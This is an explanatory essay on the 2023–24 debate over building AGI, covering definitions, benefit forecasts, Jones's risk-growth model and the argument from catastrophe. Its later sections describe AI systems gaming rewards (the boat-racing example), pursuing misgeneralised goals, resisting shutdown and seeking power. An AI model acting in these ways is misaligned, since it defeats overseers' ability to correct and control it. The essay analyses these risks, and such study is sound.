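# Whether artificial general intelligence should be built: the debate among regulators, ethicists and computer scientists in 2024

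## What the question asks and who was answering it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, such as reasoning, writing, planning and learning something new. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, cites OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek as examples of companies that intend to build it. Through 2023 and 2024, computer scientists, ethicists and regulators argued over whether anyone should. The debate was needlessly hard to follow because people used "AGI" to mean quite different machines and often answered a related question instead, such as when AGI would arrive.

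### What counts as AGI

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" goes back to 1997, when Mark Gubrud, writing on military technology, used it for systems that rival the human brain and could replace a person in almost any industrial or military operation. A few years later, Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised it among computer scientists as a term for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Their definition doesn't specify which tasks or which people, and later definitions specify them differently.

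OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition uses the labour market as its yardstick and requires autonomy, so a system that did brilliant work only when a person directed each step would not qualify. OpenAI's web page *Our vision for the future of AGI*, online in 2024, uses a looser wording, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither work nor autonomy.

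Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, replaced the single threshold for AGI with a grid. One axis is performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. The other is generality, the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. A system can easily be high on one axis and low on the other. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes the pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models as general but barely articulate.

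| Level | Performance needed | Narrow example | General systems, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess) | None |
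| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold (protein structure) | None; this would be superintelligence |

A general system's level is the minimum performance it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so excelling at a few does not raise it. Morris and colleagues think Level 2 fits many older ideas of AGI, while OpenAI's threshold is closer to Level 4. They define artificial superintelligence, in the bottom right cell, as a system that does a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. This is close to the ordinary meaning of superintelligence, which is an AI system far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

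Morris and colleagues did not settle which tasks belong in the test behind the grid, or what share of them a system must pass. More than two years later, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up framework, still found that existing tests missed parts of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with people.

The DeepMind paper rates autonomy on a separate scale, from a tool under full human control to an agent that acts alone. It notes that developers could build an AGI and choose not to let it run autonomously. On this definition, a person can favour building AGI but oppose autonomous AGI, a position that makes no sense on the charter's definition, which requires AGI to be autonomous.

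A third approach is to define AGI by one ability and set the bar very high. Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with machine-learning experience for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and needed them all to have the same kind of system in mind. He defined AGI as AI systems "better at STEM research than the best human scientists", with or without other advanced abilities, adapting the idea from Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A system that designed new drugs better than any chemist but could not run a shop would be AGI under Field's definition but not under the charter's.

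Morris and colleagues classed ChatGPT, as of September 2023, as "Emerging AGI" because they judged it Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford went further that year and said AGI had already arrived, since language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. By the charter's definition, ChatGPT was not AGI, for two reasons: it did not outperform people at most paid work, and it did nothing until a user typed something. Nor did it meet Field's definition, since it could not match a leading scientist. Depending on the definition, then, anyone who asked in 2023 whether AGI should be built was asking about either a product already on sale or a machine nobody had made.

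### Possible, soon, safe, desirable

Even with the definition fixed, people tend to conflate four questions: whether AGI is possible, when it might come, whether developers can make it safe, and whether anyone should build it. Field's questionnaire is useful here because it has separate items on each.

On feasibility, he asked whether existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, which is a narrower question than whether AGI is possible at all. A researcher can think current methods will never produce AGI and still expect some other method to work. METR describes this split between people who expect a few more years of scaling to be enough and people who think AGI needs fundamentally new approaches.

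On timing, respondents rated the statement that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about". This combines a forecast with a judgement about priorities, and a person can accept one without the other. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 may think the decades until then are barely enough time to prepare.

One statement about safety was that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. This concerns control, the ability to stop or correct a system, rather than alignment, which is whether the system pursues what its developers or users intend. Achieving both would not make AGI safe in every sense, because the system would still serve a user who wants to build a weapon.

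Whether AGI should be built is a question about values as well as facts, and no answer to the other three questions settles it. A forecast that AGI is coming anyway is no reason to welcome it. A perfectly controllable AGI could still be a bad idea if it left a handful of people in control of everyone else, and OpenAI itself lists undue concentration of power among the harms it promises to avoid. Someone who thinks AGI is dangerous may still want to build it first, for fear of who else might. The answers tend to go together in practice (Field found that views on the seriousness of the risk correlated strongly with preferred timing), but a survey that reports only expected dates, or only estimates of the chance of catastrophe, does not show what its respondents want done.

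### The answers on offer

Some people wanted AGI built as fast as possible. The best-known public statement of this view was the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023. Its central claim about AI was that slowing it down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

The leading companies mostly gave a more careful answer, which was to build AGI and do the safety work along the way. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* gives the main reason. It says safety and capability have to advance together because the company's best safety work came from working with its most capable models. If that is right, a developer who stops building also stops learning how to build safely. The company's charter adds an unusual promise about who builds AGI, though it still assumes that somebody will. If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to AGI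 first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

Others would build AGI only once stated conditions are met. This reverses the default in the careful answer, where a builder carries on unless something goes wrong. Under conditions, work stops until somebody shows that it can safely continue, so much depends on what counts as showing this and who decides. The companies' position has moved a little in this direction. In *Our principles*, published in 2026, OpenAI expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further, but it gives no test that an outsider could apply.

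Others oppose building AGI. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep The Future Human*, argues for closing "the gates to AGI and superintelligence" and sets out what to build instead. The usual alternative is tool AI, meaning capable systems built for set purposes and without general autonomy. Some opponents want stricter limits on superintelligence than on nearer-term systems. In late 2026, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quoted US congresswoman Yassamin Ansari calling for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

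The last answer is to reject the question. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) describe the term AGI as "a vague signifier" that helps technology companies avoid accountability. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) urges researchers to drop it as an aim. People who give this answer are critical of what the companies are doing, and they think that debating whether to build AGI already concedes too much to the people selling it.

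Surveys can hide some of these positions. Field offered four choices: never; eventually but not soon; soon but not as fast as possible; and as fast as possible. None of these fit a respondent who would accept AGI next year with proof of safety but not in a century without it, or one who thought the term meaningless.

### Who was answering

The computer scientists in this debate include university researchers who study machine learning and staff at the companies that build AI systems. "Ethicists" here means academic philosophers and a research community, usually called AI ethics, that formed in response to present harms such as discrimination by automated systems. A separate community, AI safety, formed in response to the dangers of more capable future systems, and most of its members come from computer science. "Regulators" here means legislators, government agencies and the international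 bodies that make or propose rules.

These groups overlap. Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the neural networks behind current AI. In July 2023 he testified to a US Senate subcommittee about how the law should address AI, and he then chaired an international scientific report on AI safety written for governments. Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist who co-led Google's Ethical AI team and later became chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, testified to the same subcommittee in September 2024. The two have comparable technical training but worry about different things, so a general account of what computer scientists think is a poor guide to the views of either.

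The company whose charter defines AGI and the company whose researchers drew up the levels both sell AI systems. They therefore have a financial interest in what counts as AGI, though this does not make their definitions wrong.

### From the pause letter to the end of 2024

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The letter asked directly whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might one day replace them, and answered that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable. Bengio signed, as did the computer scientist Stuart Russell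 and Elon Musk. No leading laboratory paused, and by July Musk had announced his own AI company, xAI.

The second letter, a single sentence, was issued by the Center for AI Safety on 30 May 2023. Its signatories held that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed this one too, along with Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The letter could attract such a broad group because it ranked a danger without proposing any action. A person could sign it while running a company that was building AGI, or while hoping to see every such company closed.

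The main events after that, up to the end of 2024, were these:

- November 2023: the British government hosted the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. In the same month the DeepMind researchers posted their levels.
- May 2024: Bengio, Hinton and more than twenty co-authors published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" in *Science*, while governments met again in Seoul.
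- August 2024: the European Union's AI Act entered into force, with duties for "general-purpose AI models", a legal category that already covered existing products and is not a synonym for AGI.
- September 2024: California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill aimed at the largest models.
- October 2024: Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics and used the attention to repeat his warnings.
- December 2024: the news site TechCrunch covered a report that Microsoft and OpenAI had a financial definition of AGI, which METR gives as $100 billion in profits.

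AI systems have advanced a long way since 2024. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which can operate other software for its user, on 3 September 2026. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collects company figures showing that the model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally believes AGI is here, but the company has not officially made that claim, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here. Experts disagree*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh said he was confident that an eight-year-old could still do trivial things that the model cannot.

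## The argument from benefits

The usual argument for building AGI is that it would do an enormous amount of good, and that people will die while they wait for it. Written out, it goes like this:

1. AGI would bring very large gains in health, science and income.
2. People cannot have those gains as soon without it.
3. Delay therefore costs lives and welfare.
4. The gains outweigh the risks.

If these claims about the benefits of AGI and the harm of delay are true, somebody should build it fairly quickly. But a person can accept them all and still reject that conclusion because they think AGI has a good chance of killing everybody.

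### How the optimists put it

Andreessen's manifesto, published on the website of his venture-capital firm, a16z, makes the argument most bluntly. He begins by listing what he considers lies about technology, including that it takes jobs, increases inequality and ruins the environment. He writes that letting people die when AI could have saved them is "a form of murder" (Fortune, 2023).

A reply in Fortune (2023) the next day asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen thought about the lives AI might end. His charge of murder holds only if the AI being held back is the AI that would have saved patients, and a halt to ever larger language models would not affect a program that spots tumours. The charge also assumes that slowing down saves nobody. A drug regulator who waits for trial results lets some patients die whom the drug would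 have saved, but few people call that murder, because trials also keep out drugs that kill.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was more optimistic and less specific. In "The Intelligence Age", an essay he posted to his site in September 2024, he wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away (Chris Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, Fortune). Three thousand days is a little over eight years. Altman predicted "massive prosperity" and wrote, "Deep learning works, and we will solve the remaining problems." Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) contrasted this with the AI products of the time, which still made things up, behaved unpredictably and cost a great deal to build and run.

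Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a much more detailed account of the benefits in *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024. He dislikes the term AGI and writes instead about "powerful AI". He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed.

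Amodei, who has worked in biology, explains why he expects the gains by starting from the economists' idea of marginal returns. More pilots, for example, don't help an air force that has run out of planes. He therefore asks where more intelligence would help and where something else would limit progress. Cells grow at their own speed, the necessary data may not exist, some systems are chaotic, and laws and habits slow adoption. Still, he thinks more intelligence is very often what biology needs. By his estimate, about one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in the field. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could also have been made sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR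 in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it.

Amodei guesses that powerful AI could make biological discoveries at least ten times as fast, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He does not predict a hundredfold increase because many experiments can't start until earlier ones have produced results. At the tenfold pace, he expects medicine to prevent and treat nearly all natural infectious disease, reduce cancer by 95% or more, prevent Alzheimer's disease, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He is less confident about poverty, and he sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy or peace.

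Amodei's optimistic essay describes what could go right with AGI if developers and governments handle the risks. He thinks the basic development of the technology is probably inevitable because market forces drive it, and the essay does not really argue that AGI should be built. Anyone who uses it to argue for building AGI has to add the claim that the benefits outweigh the risks.

### The evidence for the gains

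Amodei calls his forecasts guesses, made without any rigorous method, and expects the details to be wrong. The cancer forecast is one of the shakier ones. He supports it by pointing out that death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, which he thinks puts the world on course to eliminate most cancer this century anyway. But a century of progress at that rate, however compressed, would cut death rates by 87%, just short of a 95% cut, which would take nearly 150 years.

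The lifespan forecast has a bigger problem. Amodei considers another doubling of life expectancy on trend because it rose from about 40 to about 75 years in the twentieth century. But he acknowledges that this rise came mostly from preventing the deaths of children. To repeat it, doctors would have to slow ageing itself. As evidence that they could, he cites animals that live to 200 and existing drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%. This is thin support for the forecast on his list that matters most when weighing the gains against the risks.

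By late 2026 there was stronger evidence that systems like the one Amodei described were coming. He had said that powerful AI might come as early as 2026, and his definition includes the ability to prove unsolved mathematical theorems. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect FrontierMath score suggests progress toward that ability, but it is weak evidence for his forecasts about medicine. Mathematics needs no cell cultures, animals or clinical trials, so it is among the kinds of work that Amodei's limiting factors affect least. Even on the aggressive timetable he mentions, the health improvements he forecasts would not be due until about 2031 to 2036, and the evidence for them would be treatments in use and falling death rates.

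### Whether the gains need AGI

The best example of AI's value to science in 2024 was AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, whose creators won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry that year. AlphaFold is better than humans at this narrow task but is far from AGI. Its success is therefore evidence that AI can transform a branch of science without being AGI.

Amodei answers that AlphaFold is only a proof of principle. He expects the big gains from an AI that does a biologist's whole job, including choosing experiments, running them through laboratory robots or human assistants, and inventing methods. Turning a bacterial immune system into a gene editor took someone who knew about both and connected them, and a program that predicts protein shapes cannot make that kind of connection.

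 Narrow systems are at their weakest with connections of this kind, and that is the best reason to think generality matters.

But some of Amodei's own facts suggest that funding promising work sooner and running trials faster would speed up medicine without AGI. He writes that important discoveries often waited years because other scientists would not support promising work. He also thinks clinical trials carry needless bureaucracy. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he suggests that two would have been enough. To show that delaying AGI would do serious harm, an optimist has to estimate how much of the gain could not be achieved through these reforms and tool AI, and Amodei does not attempt this.

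His framing also implies a limit to the harm delay could do. The "compressed 21st century" consists of discoveries that human biologists would have made anyway by about 2100. AGI would bring the cures forward by some decades, and the people who would gain most are those who would otherwise have died before the cures arrived.

### Jones's calculation

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, tried to work out how much risk such gains could justify. He set out his models in a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), and a journal published the final version as *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

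In the simpler model, AI raises the growth rate of consumption, g, to 10% a year, five times the long-run American rate, but each year of use carries a 1% chance, δ, of ending humanity. After T years of use, consumption per person has grown from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). Society chooses T to maximise expected welfare, e^(−δT) × u(c), where u(c) is the welfare a person gets from a year of consuming c, and death counts as zero.

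Running the AI a little longer risks losing u(c) with probability δ. It also raises consumption by g × c, and each extra unit of consumption adds u′(c) to welfare. So it is worth carrying on as long as

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) < g / δ

"The A.I. Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk" models an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% annual risk of human extinction. In the model, society should run the AI as long as a year of life is worth less than 10 years of consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. For the average American it is worth about 6, because typical estimates value a year of life at around $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000. Society should therefore switch the AI on. As people get richer they value a year of life more, and society should switch the AI off when that value reaches 10 years of consumption.

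In Jones's model, how long society should run the AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption diminishes. Economists measure this with a number, γ, which is higher for people who are more averse to risk. When γ is 1, known as logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, however rich people already are. The value of a year of life then rises so slowly that society should run the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times as high, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. When γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is only 5, and society should never start, even under logarithmic utility. Jones says he made up both annual risk figures for illustration.

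His richer model avoids having to guess the risk. Here AI poses a single risk at the moment of adoption, and Jones solves for the level at which society should be indifferent:

δ* = 1 − (total welfare without AI) / (total welfare if AI goes well)

With γ = 2 and today's consumption set at 1, annual welfare is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption. It is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year and assumes that 1% of people die each year, for a combined discount rate of 2%. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year, and welfare over the whole future adds up to 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325. If AI raises growth to 10%, the total is 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10), or about 342. The break-even risk is therefore 1 − 325/342, about 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, the combined discount rate falls to 1.5%, total welfare is about 458, and the break-even risk rises to 29%.

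Jones also considers a "singularity", in which AI makes consumption infinite at once. These are his break-even risks:

| Utility | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly logarithmic (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

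The same model can justify a risk of 2% or of 95%, partly because Jones fits every utility curve to the same figure, the value Americans put on a year of life today. The curves meet at today's average consumption and diverge above it, so we cannot use that figure to determine which is right. With γ = 2, infinite consumption raises annual welfare from 6 to 7, and ordinary growth would eventually deliver much of that gain. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones reasonably finds this conclusion unappealing.

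Longer life avoids the ceiling because it adds years instead of making each year richer. Extinction takes away years of life and medicine adds them, so the two trade off directly. The acceptable risk therefore depends heavily on the lifespan forecast. Someone with γ = 2 who expects AI only to make people richer should refuse any extinction risk above 5 to 7%, but should accept nearly 30% if AI will also double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

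Caring more about future generations can justify either more caution or less. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the break-even risk for infinite consumption with γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if death rates stay the same, but rises from 30% to 91% if AI halves them.

The 91% comes mostly from the set-up, in which the lower death rate cuts the total discount rate from 0.55% to 0.05%. Each unit of long-run welfare therefore counts eleven times as much in the future with AI.

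The break-even risk also compares only building AI now with never building it, which is a narrower choice than the one people were arguing about. Jones notes that safety research might lower the risk, in which case waiting could be best. His formula can be used to estimate roughly how much the risk would have to fall to justify waiting. With γ = 2, 10% growth, a halved death rate and a 10% risk of extinction, well under the 29% limit, waiting a year is still better than building at once if the year's work brings the risk down to about 9.5%. Most of the harm from waiting that year is extra deaths, which would number half a per cent of eight billion people, or 40 million. Cutting the risk of extinction by half a percentage point saves the same number in expectation. Andreessen is right that delay could lead to deaths on a huge scale, but a fairly small improvement in safety would make up for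 them.

Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma': An Extension for EAs* added the option of a pause to Jones's model. His original code could miss the best solution. With the correction he posted in August 2025, some pause is optimal for certain parameter values.

### Who gets the gains

Jones's calculation assumes everyone has the average income, which hides a conflict between richer and poorer people. He points out that poor people have more to gain from growth and should accept larger risks. With γ = 2, a person who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption instead of 6. If g/δ is 5, that person should want the AI switched on and the average American should not. Because both face the same extinction risk, one must accept the choice the other prefers.

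In any case, the poorer person may not receive the gains. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, lists the division of GDP between labour and capital as a separate question from growth. The division matters for welfare because, with γ = 2, doubling the consumption of an average American adds 0.5 to annual welfare, while doubling that of someone ten times as rich adds 0.05. If the gains went mainly to the owners of AI companies, average income could rise enormously with little increase in total welfare.

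Amodei writes that it would be a terrible moral failure if AI enriched only the countries that are already rich. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. Income per person is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. In his "dream scenario", developing economies would grow by 20% a year, which would raise income per person in sub-Saharan Africa to about $12,000 in a decade. He stresses that this will not happen by default, and that automation may make development harder for countries that have yet to industrialise.

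OpenAI's *Introducing the Intelligence Age*, which followed the company's first Super Bowl advertisement, presents AGI as something that should benefit everyone and proposes to start by giving the tool to as many people as possible. Access is worth having, but a translator who can use the software for free can still lose her income to it.

### Intelligence and survival in the long run

The optimists assume that more general intelligence is worth having. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, disputes this on evolutionary grounds. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, while horseshoe crabs have lasted over 450 million years and cyanobacteria at least 2.7 billion without anything like general intelligence. Klotz argues that clever species have not fared better in mass extinctions, and that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that creates existential threats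 to the species using it. He thinks even a well-aligned AGI would carry this risk, because the danger comes from general intelligence itself. He does not want AI research abandoned, but he concludes that whoever creates a new kind of intelligent being has a duty of caution.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. Horseshoe crabs are a long-lived lineage, while *Homo sapiens* is a single young species, and a list of the oldest survivors leaves out the countless unintelligent species that died out. A fair test would compare extinction rates, but there is only one generally intelligent species to include. Klotz himself cites a finding that birds with relatively large brains die at lower rates. Persistence is also an odd standard for a debate about welfare, since a species can persist without its members living well. Klotz is still right that a few centuries of technological success are little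 evidence of whether intelligence is safe to have over the long run. That point is relevant to the size of AGI's risks, but it doesn't weaken the argument that AGI could deliver the promised cures.

The usual reply to the argument from benefits is also about the long run. Many effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, reason that extinction would destroy nearly all the future's potential value, while delaying AGI would only postpone that value slightly. On this reasoning, a utilitarian, who wants as much total welfare as possible, would accept a long delay for even a small reduction in the risk of extinction.

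Some critics inside the movement think this reasoning fails for AI. An asteroid that killed everyone would end civilisation, but AI systems that replaced humanity might build their own. If those systems were conscious and their lives went well, a strict utilitarian would count their welfare like anyone else's, and most of the future's value might survive. The vast number of future lives would then no longer be a reason for delay, and the main concern would be people alive now, who could die of diseases that AI might have cured. To defend delay for the sake of future lives, its supporters have to argue that AI minds would lack consciousness, that they would produce less of value, or that human survival deserves special weight.

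Some people accept the last of these. They value the continuation of humanity over a civilisation of machines that killed everyone, and see no reason to apologise for it. Others argue that AI systems will probably not care about the things humans care about, and that it is a strong claim, in need of evidence, to say an AI civilisation would be just as valuable. The critics answer that nobody knows which civilisation would be better, so the fair response is to suspend judgement.

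Even if we suspend judgement, one mistake is easier to correct than the other. Humans who wait can still create AI minds if they later become convinced that those minds would live well, but if AI replaces humanity and its systems turn out to feel nothing, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.

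## The argument from catastrophe

The main argument against building AGI is that it could lead to human extinction, or to people permanently losing control of their own future. Written out, it goes like this:

1. People can build AGI.
2. Its goals may differ from the ones its developers intended.
3. For most goals, it is useful to keep running and to gain resources, so a system with the wrong goals would have reason to resist correction and seek power.
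4. AGI, or the systems that follow from it, could overcome human resistance.
5. People may not notice the problem and correct it in time.
6. It is wrong to impose such a risk on everyone unless somebody has shown that it is small.

If all six premises are true, nobody should build AGI until somebody has shown that the risk is small. The first five are empirical, although the third rests partly on logic. The sixth is moral, and without it the other five imply that AGI may be dangerous but not that people should wait to build it.

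Yoshua Bengio defended each step in some form in 2024, with Geoffrey Hinton and others in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May, and alone in a July essay, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. Philosophers had already set out stricter versions. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) gives six premises that together imply a catastrophe by 2070. The premises are that powerful AI agents become affordable to build, that there are strong incentives to build them, that safe ones are much harder to make than unsafe ones that still look attractive, that some of the unsafe ones seek power, that their power-seeking grows until humanity has no power left, and that this outcome is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith did not treat the premises as certain, and he put the chance of such a catastrophe at more than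 10%. The argument above claims less than his premises do, because it requires only that the risk be too large to impose.

Sceptics often object that too many things have to go wrong in a row. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, reply that AI is already harmful today, but a biased hiring program does not make the later steps any more likely. It is better to multiply the probabilities. If someone gives each of the five empirical premises an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all five hold is 33%, which is higher than every break-even risk in Jones's table for γ = 2. At 50% each, the chance is 3%, a risk that would be worth taking in his model for faster growth alone. Having five steps does not defeat the argument, but moderate doubts about each step greatly reduce the combined probability.

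### Whether people can build AGI

A common objection to the first premise is that language models only predict the next word, or that they lack consciousness or true intelligence. Bengio answers that the danger depends on what a system can do, not how it does it. A chess program can beat a grandmaster without understanding chess as a grandmaster does.

He conceded in July 2024 that chatbots still reasoned and planned less well than people and often contradicted themselves. He thought the missing breakthrough would combine GPT-4's knowledge and command of language with the planning ability of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. He would not say how long this might take. Before its release, he and most of his colleagues had expected abilities like ChatGPT's to be decades away.

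The argument doesn't strictly need AGI. Bengio points out that a system as good as the best human AI researchers would be enough to speed up everything else, even if it was poor at other work. In *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk*, a review for philosophers, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) also drop the idea of general intelligence and ask only whether a system is very good at things that bring power, such as persuasion, hacking or making money.

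### Where the wrong goals would come from

Developers train an AI system to behave as they want rather than writing its behaviour line by line. In reinforcement learning, one of the main training methods, the system attempts a task, a reward signal scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Bales and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong.

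The first problem is that the reward does not match what the developers want. Researchers once trained a system to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points, which seemed a reasonable stand-in for winning. The system learned to steer in circles, collecting points without finishing the race.

The second can happen even when the reward is right, because training never covers every situation. In another experiment, a system learned to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters, and picked up shields because they helped against the monsters. When the researchers moved it to a place without monsters, it kept collecting shields. Its behaviour in training had fitted two different aims, and the researchers could tell which one it had learned only in the new setting.

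Giving the system safety rules does not obviously solve this. Bengio imagines an AI with a main goal and a list of safety rules in ordinary language. If the goal is easy to reach within the rules, there is no problem. If it is hard, the AI has to search for a way to satisfy both, much as a company's lawyers search for a profitable reading of the tax code. Lawmakers can close a loophole after a company has used it, but they may get few chances to do so with an AI cleverer than the best legal team.

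The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that companies have every reason to sell products that do what customers want. This is a good point about faults that show up in testing, but it fails for faults that appear only after release or that harm the company less than they harm everybody else. Bengio's examples are the drug thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, and fossil fuels.

Others think that a highly intelligent machine would have decent goals. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, said in April 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon develop the argument further. They accept that a system could be excellent at choosing means to any goal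 at all. But they argue that a machine with the richer intelligence needed to threaten humanity could also reflect on its goals, and would then revise the incoherent or unethical ones. Bales and colleagues reply that many intelligent people in history have threatened millions without revising their goals in this way. Müller and Cannon would need some reason to expect better of machines.

Defenders of the second premise often appeal to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet couples who could afford to raise ten children usually have two. If selecting for one result produced minds that care about other things, training might do the same. Critics answer that nobody planned evolution or inspected the brains it produced, whereas developers choose the training data, test the system and can retrain it before release. I think the critics are right that the analogy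 proves little. The apple collector is better evidence, because it went wrong in a training process that people designed and supervised.

### Why power would be useful

The third premise is known as instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is one worth pursuing because it helps achieve another goal, as getting money does. The premise is that certain instrumental goals help with a very wide range of final goals, so systems built for quite different purposes would converge on them. The usual list includes staying in operation, gaining resources, improving one's abilities and preventing others from changing one's goals. Bales and colleagues give the example of an AI whose only goal is to prove mathematical theorems. Money would let it hire assistants or rent more computers, and it would need to stay switched on to keep proving theorems.

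Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, is the best-known critic of the idea that AI systems will seek and acquire power. Bales cites him as an example of those who doubt it in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. In *Scientific American* in 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence. They reasoned that machines do not descend, as humans do, from animals that competed for rank and had to survive, so an intelligent machine need not want to rule anyone.

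LeCun may well be right about urges, but the theorem prover has none. It would avoid being switched off, as it would avoid a faulty proof, because either would stop it from proving its theorem. His objection therefore defeats the version of the argument found in films, in which machines resent their makers, but does little to weaken the argument from instrumental convergence.

Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, objects more persuasively that even if power helps with most of the goals a mind could have, developers will not pick goals at random from that enormous set. The argument therefore depends on whether power would help with the goals that real systems end up with. An assistant that has to book a cheap flight by noon gains nothing from controlling the electricity grid, but one that has to maximise a company's profits over ten years might. The premise is much more convincing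 for open-ended, long-term goals, which are the sort people would want a highly autonomous AGI to handle.

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI agents would tend to seek power. Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the leading theorems face five challenges.

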